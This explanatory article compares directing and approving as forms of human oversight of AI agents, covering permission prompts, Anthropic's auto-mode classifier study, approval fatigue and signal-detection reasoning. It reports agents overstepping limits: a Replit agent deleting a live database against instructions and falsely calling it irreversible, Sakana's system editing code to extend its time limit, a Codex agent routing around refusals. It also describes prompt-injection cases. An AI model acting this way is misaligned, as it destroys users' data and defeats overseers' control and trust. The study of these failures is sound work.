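# Directing and approving: two forms of human oversight of AI agents

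## How does directing an AI agent differ from approving its proposals?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans steps toward it and carries them out with tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. For example, an agent can log in to a database and change it, while a chatbot can only explain how. Agents make mistakes, some of them serious or hard to undo, so companies and regulators generally want a person to supervise the work. This human oversight takes two basic forms. In directing, the person sets the goal, divides up the job or sets limits, and the agent works within them. In approving, the agent proposes something and the person accepts or refuses it.

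Many users know approval as the permission prompt, a request to allow or deny a single action before the agent takes it. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that they were "always in control" because the system requests permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) quote this assurance as a concise statement of what many people believe about oversight, and they dispute it. They argue that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press the button.

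### From a goal to a result

Passi and Singh describe an agent as having two parts. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, interprets the user's goal and breaks it into steps. An action layer, the software that connects the model to files, programs and outside services, carries out those steps. The user then gets the result and a trace, which is a record of what the agent did.

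A person can intervene in this chain at four points. Before handing over the job, she can word the goal carefully, withhold permissions and set conditions. Once the agent has a plan, she can change or reject it. While the agent is acting, she can allow or deny individual actions, or watch and interrupt. When the output arrives, she can check it against the trace. Passi and Singh call shaping a job before execution steering, watching it real-time monitoring, and checking it afterwards post-hoc auditing. These stages are less orderly in practice, because an agent that hits an error may revise its plan partway through, so the plan a person reviewed is then out of date.

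In Passi and Singh's account, the user of an agent hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent also judges which procedure to follow. Suppose a small firm wants an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. If the owner's only instruction is "Move our customers to the new system", which sounds complete, the agent will have to decide whether someone who asked for a quote six years ago and never bought anything is a customer, what to do with two records that share an email address, and whether to keep the old data after the move.

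### Who writes the options?

Suppose first that the owner directs. She states the goal and splits the job into four parts: export the records, load them into a trial copy of the new database, check that copy against the original, and only then switch the firm over. Her one limit is that the agent must not delete the old data. The agent chooses the commands for each part, and she sees them only if she looks.

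Now suppose she approves the agent's proposals instead. She types the one-line goal, and the agent proposes sixty commands, each with a prompt to allow or deny it. One lists the tables, and another installs a conversion tool. Number 41 merges records that have the same email address, and number 58 deletes the old customer table to free up space. She clicks through them all, and the records arrive in the new system.

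The two cases differ in who writes the options. The directing owner wrote them herself, and the job includes a trial run because she thought of one. In the sixty-command version, the agent wrote the options and the owner only answered yes or no to each. Counting how often each owner stepped in would wrongly suggest that the approving owner did more of the directing, because the approving owner acted sixty times and the directing owner perhaps five times before going to lunch.

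An owner who directs an agent has to foresee at the start what might go wrong. Ours foresaw a failed transfer but not the duplicate records, so the agent decides how to merge them and turns a father and daughter who share an email address into one customer. An owner who approves the agent's proposals has to oversee it throughout the job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what effective oversight requires of an approver at each decision point: to assess the step as an expert in the task, guard against unintended outcomes, track the larger plan, and remember what the agent has already done. The approver is usually also the user, with her own work to finish. If she managed all this, she would catch the merge at command 41, which the directing owner never saw. She would also have to notice for herself that none of the sixty commands is a trial run,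 because the agent prompts her only about steps it proposes.

The test applies to individual decisions rather than whole jobs. The approving owner directed once, when she typed the goal, and the directing owner let the agent choose every command without approving any. Most real work mixes directing and approving in similar ways, so it makes sense to ask who wrote the options for the decision that settled the outcome, such as the merge or the deletion.

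Directing also depends on whether the limits hold. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a 2026 lecture on software that acts for people, opens with a failure from July 2025. On the ninth day of an eleven-day project for the business-software community SaaStr, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Its user had repeatedly told it in their conversation not to make changes, but its credentials still gave it access to the live data. The agent then wrongly reported that the damage could not be undone. Passi and Singh describe a milder case from the company Sakana AI, whose "AI Scientist" system hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it. An owner who wants her ban on deletion to hold would do better to give the agent a login without permission to delete.

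### A yes to an action and a yes to a goal

Approving a goal gives an agent far more discretion than approving an action. The UT Austin lecture restricts an approval to one exact effect on one exact state of affairs, "never a goal". Its example of the mistake is an agent with full credentials that is told to fix grades and notify everyone. The agent finds out only while running which grades to change, what the new values should be, whom to notify and how to reverse it all, so whoever approved the instruction has authorised whatever the agent later takes it to mean.

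In the lecture's remedy, the agent first prepares the action without executing it, as a record that lists the operation, its targets, the values, the timing and the conditions that must hold. Software then computes a digest of the record, a short string that changes if any detail changes. The person reviews the record and approves that digest. In the lecture's sample code, the approval expires after fifteen minutes and works only once. Just before execution, the software checks that the digest still matches and the conditions still hold. If either check fails, the approval lapses and the agent must prepare a new request. After execution, the software stores a receipt of what happened. The firm's owner would approve copying, say, 4,210 particular records, and if a salesperson edited one of them in the meantime, she would have to approve a new request.

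Requiring exact approval for every action would bring back the sixty prompts, so the lecture reserves it for actions with outside consequences, such as sending email or publishing grades. The agent can read files and make reversible local edits automatically, while destructive actions require two people or an emergency procedure. The system's designer sorts actions into these categories in advance. This is directing by the test of who writes the options, even though it produces a list of actions that need approval.

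Approving a plan falls somewhere between approving a goal and approving a command. "Copy the customer table, removing duplicates" looks harmless, but problems can arise from how the agent decides what a duplicate is. An aviation experiment suggests that people are bad at catching this kind of problem. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) reports how thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while answering instructions from air traffic control. In every scenario, either the instruction contained conflicting goals or the flight automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on conflicts caused by the automation, and were most likely to miss those when the automation did more than they expected.

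Findings from thirty airline pilots may not apply to a shop owner using a coding agent, but Mitchell and colleagues point to a similar habit among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

### Arrangements that mix the two

Several common arrangements fall between writing the instructions for a job oneself and clicking to approve someone else's. The table applies them to the database move. The last column shows what happens if the owner does nothing, which matters because people are often busy and the outcomes differ considerably.

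| Arrangement | Who writes the options | The owner's part in the database move | If she does nothing further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | The owner | Sets the four parts and forbids deletion | The agent works on within her limits |
| Standing rules | The owner, in advance, for whole classes of action | Always allows reading, never allows deleting, requires a question before any change to live data | The rules go on applying |
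| Co-planning | Owner and agent together | Edits the agent's draft, adds the trial run, keeps the checking for herself | The draft stays a draft |
| Plan approval | The agent | Accepts or refuses a written plan | The agent waits |
| Permission prompts | The agent | Allows or denies each of sixty commands | The agent waits |
| Watching and interrupting | The agent | Follows the commands on a screen and can stop them | The agent carries on |

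Co-planning and plan approval are easy to confuse because the agent may write the first draft in both. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference by describing the same hypothetical task at several levels of autonomy. A user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user and agent collaborate, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, adding and deleting steps and keeping the data analysis for herself. When the agent consults her, she can't edit the plan but can ask the agent to revise it. When the agent only seeks approvals, it shows her the plan for information and doesn't ask for feedback.

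The contrast is sharpest in how each agent handles the format of the final report. The consulting agent may ask the user what she wants from the report. The approval-seeking agent has already chosen a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks her to confirm it. If she refuses, it offers alternatives. She has a real choice in both cases, but she comes up with the options herself only when the agent asks an open question.

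A person can also direct an agent while refusing its proposal. If a firm's owner rejects a migration plan by saying "no, run it on a copy first", and the agent does so, she has directed it by adding a step. She couldn't do this if the interface only let her approve or reject the plan. The distinction therefore depends largely on whether the person's answer can add something to the plan, whatever the product calls the feature.

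### Older names and newer scales

Engineers worked on these distinctions decades before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater machines and set out a ten-level scale of automation. The scale runs from the human doing the whole job to the computer deciding and acting on its own. The computer starts working out the options at the second level. At the fifth, it selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the sixth, it tells the human about the action in time for her to stop it.

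Aviation researchers call those two middle arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the machine waits for approval, as an agent does at a permission prompt. Under management by exception, it proceeds unless someone objects, as an agent does when its owner only watches. Paul Christiano's term "approval-directed agents" refers to a proposed aim for an AI system's choices, which is to take the action it expects its overseer would rate highest. It does not refer to a procedure for asking permission.

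Directing resembles the older practice of supervisory control, in which a person oversees a process that a computer otherwise runs. The US Committee on Human Factors, reporting on a 1983 workshop that Sheridan chaired, compared the operator to a manager whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions. The committee described the operator's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. It also held that the human supervisor must always be able to set subgoals. The owner who clicks through sixty commands still does some of the monitoring and intervening, but she has given up most of the planning and instructing, where she would use what she learned.

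Feng and colleagues name the levels of their scale after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. The observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to classify the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves.

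The scale measures how far developers have designed an agent to run without its user, not who writes the options. Feng and colleagues' approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An agent that must check with its user before every action has low autonomy by their definition. The owner with sixty prompts is therefore closely involved in the job but writes almost none of it. Similarly, at the operator's end of the scale, the agent may suggest search queries or lines of code that the user just accepts.

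An agent at a lower level on the scale is not always safer. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue entirely on its own with one that first needs a simple approval from its user. A safety test might rate the second as less dangerous, but they argue that the two carry similar risks in practice.

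## How well do people check what an agent asks to do?

An approval makes an agent safer only if the person giving it would refuse something harmful. The most direct test of whether people refuse harmful actions comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans to auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action in the user's place. The company published its evidence in the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

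### One dangerous prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

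Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up more of those still answering at the fiftieth. Roughly five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue within the session can account for only a small part of the failure.

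### What the person added

Anthropic also compared the classifier's decision on each command with the tester's. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command needed approval from both the person and the classifier before it ran, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The person alone stops 13.6% and the classifier alone stops 89.0%, so adding the person to the classifier raises the rate by about half a percentage point.

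A second checker is useful for catching what the first one misses, and the testers did this less often than their overall record would predict. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that it let through, but they refused only 6, or about 5%. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also hard for people to catch.

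The calculation assumes that each tester would have given the same answer with a classifier in place. Testers might have looked less carefully if they had known about the classifier, or more carefully if they had seen only the doubtful commands.

### Would people do better with their own code?

With 1,053 people, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The set-up is a bigger source of doubt. The testers had no stake in the code and would lose nothing they cared about by clicking yes. A tester who did read the command might reasonably have decided that it couldn't hurt anyone in an environment that existed only for the study.

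Working programmers reason this way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. So the experiment probably understates how often a developer would refuse the same command on a live system.

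Other features of the design, however, would tend to raise the refusal rate. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and these were professionals facing a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Even if a real stake tripled their refusal rate, it would reach only 41%, less than half of the classifier's.

Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Auto mode lets Claude work for hours without stopping to ask, which makes the company's models more useful for long jobs, and Anthropic published the results in the post that announced the new default. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. A slant in the design seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but a different choice of commands might narrow it, and Anthropic did not list the commands in its announcement.

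Two other tests help to separate what people can recognise from what they notice in practice. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Alex Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the blatantly destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the disk. On clear dangers, the players did about as well as Anthropic's classifier. The players were different people from Anthropic's testers and judged different commands, and some scored well by refusing nearly everything. Still, it seems unlikely that most of Anthropic's testers approved because they couldn't recognise a dangerous command.

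The players had a reason to look closely, because about 34% of the commands in the game were threats and they knew the game was testing whether they could spot them. Other experiments also make danger frequent. In the simulated day that participants supervised in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session that could run past fifty prompts, and that rate is closer to ordinary use of an agent.

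The second test concerns what the prompt shows. For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file has an unremarkable name, so a reviewer can't see the problem even by reading every word of an ordinary prompt.

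Volunteers with the ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43%. A third group saw all of this plus the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. The last group saw the same facts in a display that stated the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approved 24%. Each group had only 20 people, and the analysis was exploratory. The difference between the last two groups could be chance.

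The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the best display. At the slower pace, the owner who answered sixty prompts while moving her customer records would spend over half an hour on them. By Hossain and colleagues' figures, she would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Showing people more information doesn't always help, either. The threat that players of Wauters's game missed most often was `npm run analyze`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server. Players approved the command 65% of the time, even though the game printed the script in the history just above the prompt.

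Blocking a harmless command is also an error, but a catch rate doesn't measure it. Wauters's players blocked a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether the 143 who refused were discerning or merely cautious. There is a rough figure for the classifier. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier had blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. That was an earlier version, but a classifier that reached an 89% catch rate by blocking indiscriminately would have blocked far more of those actions.

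### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August announcement. In March Anthropic put the figure at 93%. The company takes this high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and the tester experiment makes that plausible.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose that one prompt in 200 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts and look more careless by this measure than the average Claude Code user. A reviewer who refused 3% of prompts at random would match the average exactly and catch almost nothing. To tell these two reviewers apart, an experimenter has to include a command already known to be dangerous. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive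 or newer models may propose fewer things worth refusing.

Anthropic compares the 3% of permission prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans that they reject when Claude presents them for approval. The two rates measure different things, so they don't show that people examine plans thirteen times as closely as commands.

A person who rejects a plan may only want to change it. If she sends back two drafts and accepts the third, she has rejected two plans out of three but approved the job. She may have objected to the choice of database or the length of the plan, without thinking it was dangerous. A single command gives her much less to disagree with. Listing the tables in a database, for example, is nearly always fine.

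The unit of counting also differs. If the owner had a 3% chance of refusing each of her sixty prompts, she would refuse about two over the whole job and have an 84% chance of refusing at least one. Counted by job, that is a higher rate of objection than 39%. Real refusals probably cluster in certain jobs and certain users, which would lower the 84%, but the example shows how much the comparison depends on the unit.

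The 39% figure shows that many users read plans closely enough to want something different, but not whether they would notice a harmful step. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this, because the experimenters planted the dangerous command in a prompt, not in a plan. Olson and Sarter's pilots, who also had to accept or refuse instructions, often missed conflicts in them.

### Harm in real sessions

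Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions where people were doing their own work. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

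Unlike the testers, these users had something at stake, so the result is a useful check on the experiment. However, they were not assigned to a mode, and Anthropic recommends that people review actions personally when the agent is changing important production systems. The manual group may therefore have included more work that could cause serious harm. Many manual users have also set rules that allow commands in advance, so some of the harmful actions may have run without anyone reviewing them.

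The way sessions were flagged may also skew the comparison. If the safety systems tend to flag a session because the classifier has just blocked something, the auto mode group will include many sessions in which nothing bad happened, which lowers its rate of harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were in each group or why they were flagged. The 6.3% and 2.4% also apply only to flagged sessions, so neither is the risk to a user in an ordinary session.

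The classifier looks less reliable in an earlier and much smaller test. In March, Anthropic ran it on 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent's action went beyond what the task called for. In each case, an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). Usually it recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had asked for a proposed code change to be cleaned up, and the classifier took that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Employees had themselves denied some of the 52 actions, which shows that people do sometimes catch an agent overreaching when the work matters to them.

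The company wrote that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August result is consistent with this. It suggests that few people are still that careful after an hour of prompts, and auto mode's 89% applies to plainly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode with deliberately ambiguous instructions and found that it missed most of the actions it should have stopped.

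Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, agrees with Anthropic that the classifier is better than asking people to click OK every few steps, which he thinks will not produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's other claims.

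Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A testing company commissioned by Anthropic had tried 72 such attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. Willison describes a case that he thinks any version of auto mode would struggle with. A third-party package comes with instructions to download model files before running the tests, but the download tool is malicious and sends the user's data away.

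A person would probably not do better with that one. The prompt would show a plausible command to fetch some files, much like the one that 65% of Wauters's players approved. The 720 attempts can't settle the question because no human reviewer took part. The comparison was with other agents and with Claude running unguarded.

When the mode first appeared, Willison had complained more generally in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that an AI check may give different answers on different occasions. He trusts a sandbox more, a walled-off environment with fixed limits on which files and network connections the agent can use. He reaches the same conclusion at the end of his August post, where he plans to find workable ways of keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which is a form of directing.

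### What users report about themselves

Surveys can show what people think they do when they respond to a permission request, though not how many dangerous commands they catch. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 people, 48% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate because the answers were self-reported. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, many of them in Sweden and Brazil, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

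Most respondents described checking selectively, which saves effort. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This policy is sensible, and people following it should have caught the command in Anthropic's experiment, which was both dangerous and out of place. But people have to read a prompt to know whether it needs a closer check, so someone who clicks after recognising only its general appearance won't know to slow down.

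The interviews suggest how this happens. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another reads each one and finds it exhausting. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, lets the agent write it without reading anything, tests the result and ships it if it works. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a record of what the user wants, since the user may only have been in a hurry.

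Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the job another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Anthropic's experiment counted a refusal as a catch, but in real work a refusal may block one command and leave the agent free to look for another that does the same thing.

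### What happened when files were lost

One way to check whether careless approval is the usual cause of damage is to look at reports of damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 of the reports, the harm had happened. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses not yet exploited.

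User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched on auto-approve, so the agent's actions ran without review. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. In one of these, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine way to install a program, and approving it authorised whatever code the file contained. The two groups overlap by at least six reports, so at most 25 involved an uninformative prompt without auto-approve switched on.

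Both groups differ from the tester who sees a clearly dangerous command and approves it. The more common failure in these reports happened earlier, when someone tired of prompts stopped them from appearing. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Public reports are an uneven sample because people have more reason to post about losing files to a software flaw than to admit they approved an obvious deletion. The collection also doesn't count the sessions in which approval prompts were on and worked, so it can't show whether people who kept them on were safer. Zhong and colleagues explain that users give up the prompts because a session without auto-approve can involve hundreds of them, many of which don't show what the command will do to the files.

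## Why does attention fall as requests repeat?

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after fifty prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, but a person may approve carelessly for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies. She may have stopped noticing a prompt that always looks the same. She may have concluded, perhaps correctly, that danger is too rare to justify much checking. She may have run out of attention. Or the prompt may not show what the action will do, so reading it doesn't help her.

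### Warnings that people stop seeing

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a stimulus when it is repeated without consequence. On the standard account, the brain stores a model of what it has seen and automatically compares each new sight with it. If the new sight matches the model, the person relies on the model and looks less closely. Habituation starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and kept falling with further exposures.

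People in a brain scanner may also get tired. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer experiment that could separate tiredness from the effect of repetition. Fifteen people spent about half an hour in a scanner on each of five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Every day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, 20 of them new that day. A tired person would look less at everything, including the new pictures, so any extra decline for the repeated ones had to come from repetition.

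Both the brain response and the eye movements showed that extra decline, within each session and across the week. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

Someone who looks less at a familiar warning might still respond to it correctly, so Vance and colleagues tested the behavior of 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, each student installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and used a quiz to check that they knew the rule.

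Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. For the other students, the store kept changing the warning's appearance, and their rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

Habituation explains this result better than the other causes do. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, too few to exhaust them. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so danger wasn't rare, and the students knew which permissions to look for. However, nothing bad happened to students who broke the rule, so they may have learned that ignoring the warnings was harmless. Vance and colleagues reply that the students with changing warnings suffered no harm either, yet stayed more careful. That explains the gap between the groups but not the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing, some of whom may well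 have decided that the rule didn't matter.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In three experiments, *The Fog of Warnings* found that people who get used to ordinary notifications start to ignore security warnings too, even if they know the difference. Making the warnings look or work differently reduces the effect. If an agent uses the same box and the same two buttons to ask to list a folder and to ask to delete a table, each harmless request makes the user a little less likely to notice a dangerous one. A designer could make dangerous requests look different, but the software would first have to recognise which requests are dangerous.

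Many people never start reading permission requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues watched 24 Android users install a shopping coupon app. The last screen before installation listed the app's permissions. Four users looked at the list, ten others knew it existed, and the remaining ten didn't know the screen showed permissions. Three of those who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read such lists. Another user had once worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

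### When danger is rare

That last user had noticed the requests but had changed her mind about how much they mattered. Researchers who study visual search see a similar change when targets become rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in a series of images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that experiment missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

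Experts show the same effect in high-stakes work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Even so, only about 1% of the scans they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 scans in one session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other 8.

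The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how rare cancer was, so other differences may explain some of the gap. Evans and colleagues point out that lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists missed more cancers when they thought they were reading real patients' scans.

People are even more likely to miss extremely rare targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a phone game about airport security found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

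These tasks are a reasonable comparison for permission prompts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that older vigilance research used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays there until someone answers it.

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from a harmless object, or because they want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a large effect on how much evidence people required but no reliable effect on their ability to tell the difference. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects on required evidence, which can mean that journals favoured striking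 results, so the true effect may be smaller than the reported average.

### What would a tireless reviewer miss?

Signal-detection theory, the mathematics behind that distinction, shows why a sensible person would demand more evidence when danger is rare. Suppose a reviewer scores each request by how suspicious it looks. Dangerous requests usually score higher than safe ones, but the scores overlap, so she has to choose a cut-off and refuse everything above it.

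Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous. Approving a request has an expected cost, which is the chance that it is dangerous times the cost of a missed danger. Refusing it costs the chance that it is safe times the cost of a wrong refusal. A reviewer who wants to minimise her expected cost refuses when

evidence ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a missed danger)

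The evidence ratio measures how much more likely a dangerous request is than a safe one to get a score like this. If half of all requests are dangerous and both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1, so she refuses anything that looks more dangerous than safe. If one request in 100 is dangerous and a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the right-hand side is 99 × 1/10, or 9.9, so the evidence ratio must be almost ten times as high before she refuses.

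We can assume that the scores of safe and dangerous requests follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres two standard deviations apart. That distance is her sensitivity, d′. If β is the right-hand side of the inequality, she catches a share Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′) of the dangerous requests, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 9.9, that share is Φ(−0.15), or 44%.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Cost of a miss, in wrong refusals | Dangerous requests caught | Safe requests refused |
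|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 74% | 9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 98% | 56% |

In the second row, a reviewer who never tires and reads every prompt still misses more than half of the dangers, and she is right to accept this. Out of 1,000 requests, 10 are dangerous. She catches four or five of them and wrongly refuses 16 safe ones. If each missed danger counts as ten wrong refusals, her errors total about 72. With the stricter cut-off from the first row, she would catch eight dangers but refuse 157 safe requests, for a total of about 173. Approving everything without looking would give a total of only 100.

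She would also approve 98% of all requests, close to the 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code users. The match doesn't show that users are this rational, because the inputs are assumptions. It is plausible that at most 1% of requests are dangerous, since Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of employees' ordinary actions.

The cost ratio is harder to defend. A wrong refusal may waste a minute, while recovering from the loss of a live database can take weeks, so a miss could easily be a thousand times worse. A reviewer who gave misses that much weight would catch nearly every danger but refuse more than half of the safe requests, and few people would keep using an agent on those terms. Making dangerous requests easier to recognise eases this trade-off. If d′ rose from 2 to 3 in the second row, the reviewer would catch 77% of the dangers and refuse slightly fewer safe requests than before.

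### Boredom and the limits of practice

Another explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the task or something else.

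People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the targets usually added little to the prediction of who would miss them. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity leads people to miss targets largely by making their minds wander, and probably has some direct effect too.

Their design may have understated the direct effect because they never told people whether an answer was right. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity raises the demand for evidence more when people get feedback after every trial. The user of an agent gets only partial feedback. After a harmful approval, she may see the job carry on normally, just as it does after a harmless one, and discover the damage much later.

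Either way, the effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find rare targets was interrupting the usual run of images, few of which contained targets, with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. False alarms also rose, as the formula predicts when people expect more targets.

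An agent could copy this by occasionally showing fake dangerous prompts, but the evidence for planted tests is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that breast screening with planted tests was no more sensitive than double screening. Raising the stakes may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect.

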